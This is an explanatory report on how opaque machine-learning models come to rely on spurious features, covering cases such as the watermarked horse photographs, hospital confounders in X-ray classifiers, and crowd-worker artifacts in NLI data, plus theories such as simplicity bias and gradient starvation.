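# How opaque models come to rely on less relevant features, and how that reliance is detected

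## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules somebody wrote down. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for "horse", and a credit model takes a loan application and returns an estimated risk of default. A feature is any property of the input that the model can respond to, such as a single column of a table (income) or a pattern across many pixels (a grassy background). A model relies on a feature to the extent that its output changes when the feature changes. Some models rely heavily on features that have little to do with the question and still score well on the usual tests.

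### The copyright tag

A well-known case concerns programs that recognise horses in photographs. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two object-recognition programs on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to test such programs on twenty kinds of object, including boats, sheep and horses. One program was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes many small descriptions of local texture, pools them into one long list of numbers per image, and takes a weighted sum of those numbers.

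The network had a higher mean average precision than the Fisher vector classifier, 72.12 against 59.99. Average precision measures how reliably a program ranks pictures containing an object above pictures without it, and 100 is perfect. The network led by about 25 points on sheep but by only about one point on horses, 81.60 to 80.45. A reader of the score table would have concluded that the two programs had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

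Bach and colleagues then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a model's output score among the pixels and displays the shares as a heatmap. The network's heatmap showed relevance on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's showed almost all of it in the bottom-left corner of the picture, which contained a copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found similar tags on about 20% of the horse pictures. Nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace them to the website Flickr, from which a program gathered the photographs and where horse pictures in particular often carried a watermark.

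A heatmap suggests what a model uses, but editing the image and checking how the output changes gives better evidence. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse".

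The published edits cover only a few images, but the average heatmap for the whole class also peaks in the tag's corner, so the classifier probably relied on the tag across the class. The tag appears on only one horse picture in five, however, so it cannot account for a score of 80 by itself. Many of the other horse pictures came from show-jumping events, and the classifier also used the hurdles in those. The network used a different shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the edge of the image. The group discovered this by sorting heatmaps into clusters, a method that also picks out the tag.

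### Clever Hans

The title of the 2019 paper refers to another horse, Hans, which the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to count, read and calculate, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the experiments that settled whether Hans had these abilities. He showed Hans numbered cards, and alternated trials in which the questioner knew the number with trials in which nobody present did, so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the failures. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew it and in 8% of the 49 in which nobody did.

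Pfungst next fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89% of his answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could make Hans fail by holding the movement back, and could stop the tapping at any number by making it on purpose.

Like the experiment with the tag, this one removes the cue and then supplies it where it does not belong. Ordinary performances could not show whether Hans was calculating or watching people's heads, because the questioner nearly always knew the answer. An earlier test with smaller blinders also misled some observers, who concluded that Hans had no need to see anyone when he could sometimes peer over the edge.

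### Why an ordinary test is silent about reliance

A trained model is a mathematical function f(x; θ). Here x is the input, and θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the function turns inputs into outputs. Training begins with labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), for instance photographs that people have marked "horse" or "no horse". A loss ℓ measures how far an output lies from its label, and the training procedure searches for parameters that make the average loss small:

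L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Neural networks usually get there by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(θ) contains, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The procedure moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction,

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

and repeats, with the learning rate η setting the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples in place of all n. The final round of training for the horse network took 15,000 such steps, with 256 image patches in each and a learning rate of 0.001.

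The loss in this basic form depends only on outputs and labels, not on how the model produced those outputs. A parameter change that lowers the loss by using the tag therefore counts as much as one that lowers it by using the animal. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the same point about a set of pictures of land birds and water birds, in which most water birds appear in front of water. The model receives pictures and labels during training, but no information about what makes a bird a water bird.

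A model could also reduce the loss by memorising its examples. To catch this, developers split the data at random before training and hold one part back for testing. A model that has only memorised the training pictures does badly on the held-out part, but one that relies on a shortcut does well because the random split puts examples of the shortcut in both parts. The Fisher vector classifier, for example, was trained on one part of PASCAL VOC 2007 and tested on another, and some of the horse pictures throughout the collection had tags.

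Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched the category. It had learned to rely on position, which the first test could not reveal because position still matched the category in those pictures.

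A short calculation gives the limit. Take a rule g that responds to the horse and a rule h that responds to the tag. Let ε be the share of pictures, in the source that supplies both training and test data, on which g and h give different answers. Their accuracies on that source can then differ by at most ε:

|Pr(g(x) = y) − Pr(h(x) = y)| ≤ Pr(g(x) ≠ h(x)) = ε

If g and h never disagree, no test set from that source, of any size, can distinguish them. If they disagree on 1% of pictures, they will disagree on only about ten in a test set of 1,000, and the resulting difference in average score is easy to mistake for noise. Even an exact measurement of that difference would not show which feature produced it.

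Testing a model on data from a different source can help show what it relies on. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the pixel-counting rule would fail on a test set with objects of random size. A drop in accuracy on new data is a sign that something in the model fails to carry over, but linking the drop to a particular feature requires varying that feature. Someone has to think of the feature first, and nobody had thought of a copyright tag until they saw the heatmaps.

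### Three meanings of "relevant"

The tag was highly relevant in the sense of statistical association, where knowing the feature changes the odds of the answer. It appeared distinctively on horse pictures, and Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that the inference from tag to horse is valid within that collection. Relevance can also mean a causal connection, so that changing the feature and nothing else would change the answer. The tag is not relevant in this sense, because erasing it leaves the horse in the picture. Or relevance can mean legitimacy, in which case the feature must be one that the people responsible for the decision, or the law that governs it, would accept as a reason.

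In lending, a feature can be relevant in one sense but not in another. Suppose a bank wants to predict whether applicants will repay. Monthly debt payments as a share of income are associated with repayment, affect it, and are a legitimate ground for a lending decision. The formality of an applicant's covering letter may be associated with repayment, perhaps because people with steady office jobs write more formally, but rewriting the letter does not give the applicant more money, and a bank would have trouble defending formality as a ground for refusal. A divorce can cause missed payments by lowering household income, so it is causal and probably associated with repayment, but it is not a legitimate ground where the law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. Old late payments may do little to cause new ones, since both can stem from the same strained finances, yet lenders and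 regulators widely accept a record of late payments as a reason.

A cause can be uncorrelated with its effect in the data. Irregular income makes missed payments more likely, but if the bank has always given people with irregular income smaller loans, their default rate may be the same as everyone else's. In the bank's files, irregular income alone would then have no association with default for a model to learn.

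So nobody can tell from the data which features should count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls some input features relevant to solving a given task in the intended way, and any correlation between another feature and the answer spurious, even a perfect one. The division depends on the task, so if the aim were to sort the bird pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the birds' plumage spurious. Geirhos and colleagues likewise place the intended solution "in the eye of the beholder".

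A core feature is one that bears on the question the model should answer, and a shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without bearing on that question. (Geirhos and colleagues instead use "shortcut" for the decision rule, and in the 2024 survey it means a model's use of a spurious correlation.) Legitimacy can be a stricter requirement. Divorce bears on repayment, for example, but a lender may still have no right to use it. People have to decide whether a feature is core or legitimate, but an experiment can determine whether a model relies on it.

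### Coefficients, reliance and opacity

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. The size of a coefficient does not measure how much the model relies on the feature, because it depends on the feature's units. Suppose a credit score contains the terms 0.00002 × income in dollars and 0.5 × formality, where formality runs from 0 to 1. The coefficient on formality is 25,000 times as large, yet a $50,000 difference in income moves the score by 1.0, while formality can move it by at most 0.5. If the bank recorded income in thousands of dollars, the coefficient on income would become 0.02 and every applicant's score would stay the same.

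A model's reliance on a feature is the change in its output, f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a copy of the input x with that feature changed. In a linear model, this equals the feature's coefficient times the size of the change. The coefficient is still a poor guide to relevance, because a feature unrelated to the answer can have a large coefficient if it cancels noise in another feature. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable.

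In a nonlinear model, reliance on a feature depends on the input, so no single number describes it. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with measurements of iris flowers. A linear classifier separates one species from two others by sepal width for every flower, while a nonlinear classifier combines width and length differently from one flower to the next. A feature that makes no difference to most of a nonlinear model's decisions may therefore determine a few.

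The Fisher vector classifier falls between the two because its last step is linear. It turns each image into roughly 330,000 numbers (161 for each of 256 reference patterns in each of eight image regions), and the horse detector has a coefficient for each number. No coefficient belongs to the tag alone, because the tag affects many of the numbers, and those numbers also depend on everything else in that part of the image.

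In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: a company or state may keep a model secret, the people it affects may lack the training to understand it, or its scale and form may prevent even an expert with full access from understanding it. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and education or outside experts can make up for a lack of training. The horse classifier had neither problem, since the photographs and software were public and the people who worked with them were specialists.

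In this report, a model is opaque if no one can tell from its parameters what it bases a decision on. A credit model with ten columns and ten coefficients can be secret without being opaque, because its owner can work out from the coefficients how a change in any column affects the score. A neural network with millions of parameters can be opaque even to its owner, who can calculate its exact output for any input and still not know which features produced it.

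## How irrelevant inputs come to predict the right answer

An irrelevant feature can correlate with the right answer in a dataset without anyone planning it, as the copyright tag did in the horse photographs. Such correlations can come from the places that supply the examples, the people who write or label them, a developer's choice of what counts as the right answer, or recurring patterns in large collections of text.

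### What makes a correlation spurious

Let y be the answer and a an attribute of the input, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken. The two are correlated when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the answer:

P(y | a) ≠ P(y)

The correlation is spurious if, in addition, *a* is irrelevant to the question the model should answer. In one collection of chest X-rays from two hospital systems, about 10% of all X-rays showed pneumonia, but 34% of those from one system did. This correlation is spurious because a hospital's name is not a sign of pneumonia.

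In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) define a spurious correlation by the inequality alone, which is too broad. In their sample of film reviews, 84% of the reviews with words such as "stupid" or "crap" were negative, compared with about half of all reviews. These words satisfy the inequality, but they are relevant because reviewers use them to express a low opinion. The definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* excludes such cases because it includes a condition about relevance.

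Researchers also call these correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data change, as *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains. Many do, but some hold almost everywhere. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a tube at any hospital. A model that detects the tube could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss undiagnosed patients, because they don't have a tube yet.

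*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues, also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Water birds spend more time near water, so even a perfectly representative set of photographs would contain that correlation. If a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of water birds, that correlation comes from how somebody gathered the pictures. The survey notes that chance can have the same effect in a small dataset. More careful sampling can remove the correlation between water birds and the signature, but not the one between water birds and water.

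The inequality describes only the data, not the model trained on it. Two models trained on the same data can differ in whether they use a given spurious correlation, as the two horse classifiers did with the tag.

### Hospitals and scanners

The X-rays with the 34% pneumonia rate came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined 42,396 of the hospital's films with 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the rate was 1.2%. They kept 3,807 films from Indiana University's hospital network, where the rate was 1.0%, for an outside test. Mount Sinai's rate was high partly because most of its films came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's films also used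 a looser standard, counting a film as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen film with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two sources and 0.815 on the films from Indiana.

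The same network reached an AUC of only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. The combined AUC can exceed both because it also compares films from different hospitals, where recognising the hospital usually helps. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the positive films, and NIH supplied 80% of the negative ones. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film has an AUC equal to the average of those shares, about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

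To test whether networks exploit differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals, researchers built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
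| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on films from the same hospitals. Pneumonia had not become easier to see, so the networks probably used the hospital to predict it. The decline at Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of its films were positive and the margins of error are wide. Combining hospitals clearly inflated scores on films from those hospitals, but it did not clearly harm performance elsewhere. Networks trained on the original Mount Sinai or NIH films alone scored 0.756 and 0.725 at Indiana, below the combined network's 0.815.

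Later accounts often name a more specific shortcut than the hospital. Ye, Zheng and colleagues write that pneumonia models relied on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. But the heatmaps that highlight the token come from a different network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films. That network could identify an NIH film from most individual regions of the image, so it did not need the token. The pneumonia network probably used the hospital to make its predictions, but the experiments do not establish which marks it used to identify the hospital.

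Training on data from a single hospital does not prevent the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% among inpatients and 32.8% in the emergency department.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of shortcut with 23,602 hip X-rays, all from Mount Sinai's hospital system. Its model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The same image features could also be used to identify which type of scanner was used, almost perfectly (AUC 1.00), and to some extent whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). A model given only such facts about hospital procedure, and no images, predicted fractures with an AUC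 of 0.89.

The group had no outside hospital for comparison, so they changed the test set. For each film with a fracture, they selected one without a fracture from a patient similar in chosen respects. Matching should make little difference if the model detects the fracture itself, but if it relies on age or the scanner, matching on those variables takes away its advantage.

- With controls chosen at random, the AUC was 0.77.
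- With controls matched on age and sex, it was 0.76.
- With controls also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls, it was 0.67.
- With controls matched on the scanner and other hospital variables as well, it was 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

The model was weak. Only 572 of its training films showed a fracture, and the researchers reduced each image to ten numbers before the final step. They ran a similar test on a stronger model, built by Gale and colleagues in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model was trained on more fractures and used a detailed crop of the hip joint, but the researchers also had fewer variables for matching its patients. So a model can appear to detect fractures while using only scanner and patient data, but a model trained in a hospital does not have to rely on them this way.

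Both studies are several years old, but in January 2026 a review by Pathak, Gupta and Jain, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, still listed hospital identity and scanner artefacts among the shortcuts that chest X-ray classifiers use. For programs that assess skin lesions, it listed rulers, skin tone and lighting. The review gives no accuracies for these cases, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in recent systems.

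### The habits of crowd workers

People can also introduce spurious correlations when they write the data. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide how they are related. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. Given the premise that two dogs are running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. Because the label depends on how the sentences are related, a model should rarely be able to predict it from the hypothesis alone.

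To build the Stanford dataset SNLI, researchers showed paid crowd workers a photo caption (the premise) and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It chose the correct label 67.0% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been correct 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it was correct about 53% of the time.

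The classifier could do this because the workers, doing a repetitive job, had written their sentences in similar ways. To write an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral sentence, they often added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentence longer. For a contradiction, they added a negation or said the people in the picture were asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The workers' instructions may have encouraged some of this. The sentences about dogs and pets above come from those instructions, which also included a neutral example with puppies running "to catch a stick".

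In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found that 88% of the SNLI hypotheses they counted with the word "sleeping" were contradictions, as were all 52 with "Nobody". Their hypothesis-only model was clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Not all of those six had hypotheses written by crowd workers. In one dataset, researchers had produced hypotheses by swapping single words in existing sentences, and bad swaps left grammatical errors that were associated with the label "not entailed".

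Researchers often express the strength of such a tie as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it does not. From the percentages that Ravuru and Srivastava report for negation words in MultiNLI hypotheses, one can work out what 3,000 sentence pairs would look like, with 1,000 for each label:

| | Contradiction | Other label |
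|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 316 | 280 |
| No negation word | 684 | 1,720 |

With a negation word, the odds of contradiction are 316/280, or about 1.13. Without one, they are 684/1,720, or about 0.40. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.8 (2.86 in the paper, which uses unrounded figures). A ratio of 1 would mean no association. In terms of the definition, P(contradiction | negation) is 0.53 and P(contradiction) is 0.33.

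An odds ratio does not depend on how common contradictions are in the dataset, which makes it convenient for comparing datasets. It also does not show how many examples a pattern affects. The highest ratio in the same analysis, 10.01, is for pairs with a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis, but only 1% of contradictions fit that pattern.

A high odds ratio also doesn't show that a model uses the pattern. Gururangan and colleagues tried to test this by splitting the SNLI test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three full models, which received both sentences, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the workers' habits. The gap is consistent with that, but examples without a clue in the hypothesis may also be harder in other ways.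 The full model must also have used the premise, because a model that used only the hypothesis could hardly reach 72.7% on examples where the hypothesis had misled another classifier.

Later experiments gave mixed results. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) describes a test on MultiNLI in which researchers deleted the premise from the input of models trained on both sentences. An older recurrent network still got 45.2% right, but the language models BERT and RoBERTa fell to about 35%, the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. Their low scores don't rule out that BERT and RoBERTa rely on the hypothesis alone when given both sentences, because a model may behave differently when one is missing.

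*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) kept both the premise and the hypothesis but edited the premise so that the correct label changed. The models tested could follow the change even when the hypothesis pointed to the old label. A wider follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models sometimes rely on one part of the input, depending on the task and the data. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK method removes a pattern and checks whether the output changes. They could not confirm that either BERT or RoBERTa used the pattern with the odds ratio of 10.

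### The wrong target

In the cases so far, the label was meant to be the answer people wanted. Sometimes developers instead record a label y that differs from what people want to know, y*, because y is easier to obtain. A feature may then predict y very well but carry little information about y*, and training still rewards the model for relying on it.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm. A large academic hospital used its scores to choose patients for a programme that gives extra help to people with complex health needs. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care. Race was not an input, but other inputs carried information about it.

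The cost of care is an imperfect substitute for medical need. Sick people use more care, but spending also depends on whether people can get to a doctor and on how doctors treat them. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for White patients. Signs of low past spending therefore correctly predicted low future spending, even when the patient was very ill.

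Black patients at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. An ordinary test on held-out data would not have revealed the difference in illness, because the labels in that data were also costs. A test at another hospital would have missed it too if that hospital had also used costs as labels.

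The group then trained new models on the same kind of records and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. This comparison isolates the effect of the target better than the audit of the commercial scores could. The count of illnesses is also an imperfect measure of need, because people who seldom see a doctor collect fewer diagnoses. But Black patients were also sicker at the same commercial score as measured by blood pressure and laboratory results, which do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis.

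### Sentence patterns in text corpora

Language models learn from more text than anyone could read, and in that text a sentence's form often correlates with its topic. Recipes are full of commands, and exam questions have their own stock phrasing. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn to treat the grammatical form of a request as a sign of its subject area. They describe form using syntactic templates, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

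For a controlled test, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia, such as the country in which a city lies or the genre of a book, and wrote sentences using a different template for each kind of fact. Every sentence had to be neutral about its subject, so the template for countries states that the city "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country. They then continued training OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 such examples. The link between template and kind of fact is a planted shortcut, meaning that experimenters put it into the data themselves so that they know what the model could have learned.

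Afterwards they asked for the same facts in the familiar sentence and in a sentence that belonged to another subject area. They also varied the wording of each. For the largest model they trained, with 13 billion parameters, the shares of correct answers were:

| Wording | Familiar subject area | Sentence from another area |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
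| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The smaller models showed similar drops for the exact sentence, from 0.93 to 0.42 with 1 billion parameters and from 0.92 to 0.51 with 7 billion, so greater size did not prevent the effect. Antonyms had little effect in the familiar sentence, although they should have changed its meaning.

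Grammatical form alone was not enough, however. Shaib and colleagues open with an example in which a model answers the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France", but in the controlled test the largest model's score fell to 0.13 when it was given random words in the right grammatical order. The models seem to have relied on a mixture of sentence structure and familiar wording. When a neutral sentence mentions only an "association" with Paris, its form may also be the only clue to whether the answer should be a country or something else. The experiment therefore shows that models readily learn to link form with subject, but it is weaker evidence that this link would override a clearly worded question.

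The group also tested finished models on instructions from FlanV2, a public training collection that pairs tasks with fixed templates. One task was to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 got 85% right with templates they classed as familiar and 48% with the others. GPT-4o got 69% and 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick got 33% with both. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks, and the group tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

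These figures are also less reliable than those from the planted shortcut because of how the researchers sorted the templates. They did not know which combinations of template and input had appeared in each model's training data, so they counted a template as familiar for a given input if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as unfamiliar if it did not. A template that causes errors for any reason is therefore counted as unfamiliar, and it will probably still cause errors after a few words are replaced with synonyms. Some of the drop from 0.85 to 0.48 would appear even in a model that had learned no link between sentence form and subject.

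## Why training can favour an easy feature over a better one

Many datasets that contain a shortcut also contain a core feature that predicts the answer at least as well. A model trained on such a dataset may still rely on the shortcut, because training favours both features that predict well and features that are easy to extract from the input.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated these two influences with artificial data. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the right answer in the training data when taken alone. Its availability is how easily a model can extract it, apart from how well it predicts. The researchers generated each example from two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s:

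1. Choose a label y, either +1 or −1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Draw z_c and z_s from bell curves with variance 1, centred on yμ_c and yμ_s. Both numbers then tend to have the same sign as the label, and a larger μ makes the sign a better guide. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85. Within each class, the two numbers have a covariance of 0.6.
3. Multiply each number by an amplification factor α and spread it over 100 input values along a random direction w. The network receives only the sum, x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c.

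Amplifying a feature does not change its predictivity, because multiplying a number by a positive constant leaves its sign unchanged. It only makes the feature a larger part of the input.

An ideal classifier would undo the amplification. With predictivities of 0.90 for the core feature and 0.85 for the shortcut, it would go by the sign of 1.03 z_c + 0.42 z_s and be right about 90.7% of the time. Even this classifier makes some use of the shortcut, so the researchers measured how far a network exceeded it. They gave each trained network n = 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features and calculated

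reliance = (2/n) ( |Σᵢ ŷᵢ sign(z_s,i)| − |Σᵢ ŷᵢ sign(z_c,i)| ),

where ŷᵢ is the network's decision, coded as 1 or 0. The score is +1 for a model that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that follows both equally. It compares two features over a whole range of inputs, unlike the change in output for a single input. The shortcut bias is the excess over the ideal classifier:

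bias = reliance_model − reliance_optimal

When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The paper plots the decisions of one network, which had a bias of 0.53.

To study the effect of depth, Hermann and colleagues set the core feature's predictivity to 0.90, the shortcut's to 0.85 and the amplification ratio α_s/α_c to 64. The bias toward the shortcut grew with the number of layers. They also varied the activation function, which a network applies to the weighted sums in each layer. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without such a function the network is linear, and all its layers together amount to a single weighted sum. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer with ReLU or a similar function was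 enough to produce it.

The paper supports this contrast with a proof about very wide two-layer networks. A linear network is equally sensitive to the scaling of both features, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, which combines availability and predictivity. At an availability ratio of 64, the shortcut's product is about 52 times the core feature's, despite its lower predictivity. But the proof assumes almost no variation within each class and replaces the ReLU network's kernel with a simpler curve. The difference also appears only in a ninth derivative, so the result indicates the direction of the bias but little about its size. The proof therefore does not establish Hermann and colleagues' claim that shortcut bias is an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures.

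A feature in an image can be more available because it covers more pixels. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network relied too much on the circle when the circle was four times as large as the square, even if the square was the better predictor.

The researchers found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a collection of images that combine photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. The bird indicated the right label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour raised that accuracy. CelebA, a collection of celebrity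 photographs, gave a similar result when the model had to predict the label "attractive" and the other feature was a smile.

Size cannot be the only thing that makes a feature available. The copyright tag in the horse photographs filled only a corner, but it looked much the same and appeared in the same place each time, which probably made it easy to detect.

### Simplicity bias

Researchers often describe these results as simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, describes an influential 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to small photographs of objects, so that either half was enough to predict the label. The networks used only the digits. Using larger networks, regularisation, adversarial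 training or combinations of several networks did not change this.

Models also tend to learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), an essay that argues for studying how models change as they learn, reviews evidence that networks first pick up differences between the average inputs of each class, then correlations between pairs of input values, and later more complicated statistics. Language models similarly begin with the frequencies of single words and word pairs. The essay also raises the possibility that training may instead favour frequent patterns, which may happen to be simple.

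"Simple" needs a definition before it can explain anything. In Hermann and colleagues' main experiment, both features enter the input in the same linear way, so the shortcut is louder rather than simpler. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define simplicity by the number of bits it takes to describe a model. They propose that a trained network resembles the model p that minimises

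L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the model's description, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost.

Suppose a background rule takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.2 bits per example to correct its errors, while a rule based on the bird takes 1,100 bits plus 0.1 per example. The background rule has the lower total for fewer than 10,000 examples. Beyond that the bird rule does, so more data would remove the shortcut.

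More data can also push a network towards a shortcut. Recognising hospitals from complicated traces in their X-rays, for example, takes many bits, so this shortcut is worth learning only with a large dataset. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on digits with a simple colour cue and a complicated watermark that identified the source. The features that networks used changed with the amount of data much as predicted. The researchers had built these images and could control the difficulties, but nobody knows the description lengths in advance for an ordinary photograph collection.

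### Gradient starvation

A preference for simple functions does not explain why a network stops short of learning the better feature as well. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, offer a mechanism based on the loss. For a task with labels +1 and −1, let f(x) be the network's output and let m = y f(x) be the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. The usual logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient for one example is

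∇ℓ = − [1 / (1 + e^m)] · y ∇f(x).

The factor in square brackets determines how hard the example pulls on the parameters:

| Margin | Factor |
|---|---|
| −5 (confidently wrong) | 0.9933 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 (confidently right) | 0.0067 |

Take 1,000 examples in which an easy feature and a harder one both indicate the right label.

1. At the start, the outputs are near zero, so every example pulls with a factor of 0.5. The total pull towards each feature is 500, in units of one example at full strength.
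2. A step in the direction of the easy feature changes the output more, so the margins rise mainly through that feature.
3. When the easy feature has raised every margin to 5, each example pulls with a factor of 0.0067.
4. The signal for the harder feature comes from the same examples and carries the same factor. Its total pull has fallen from 500 to 6.7, although the feature predicts as well as it ever did.

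Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the result with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can get every move in the book right by following the arrows, and further training on the same pages then does little to teach it chess.

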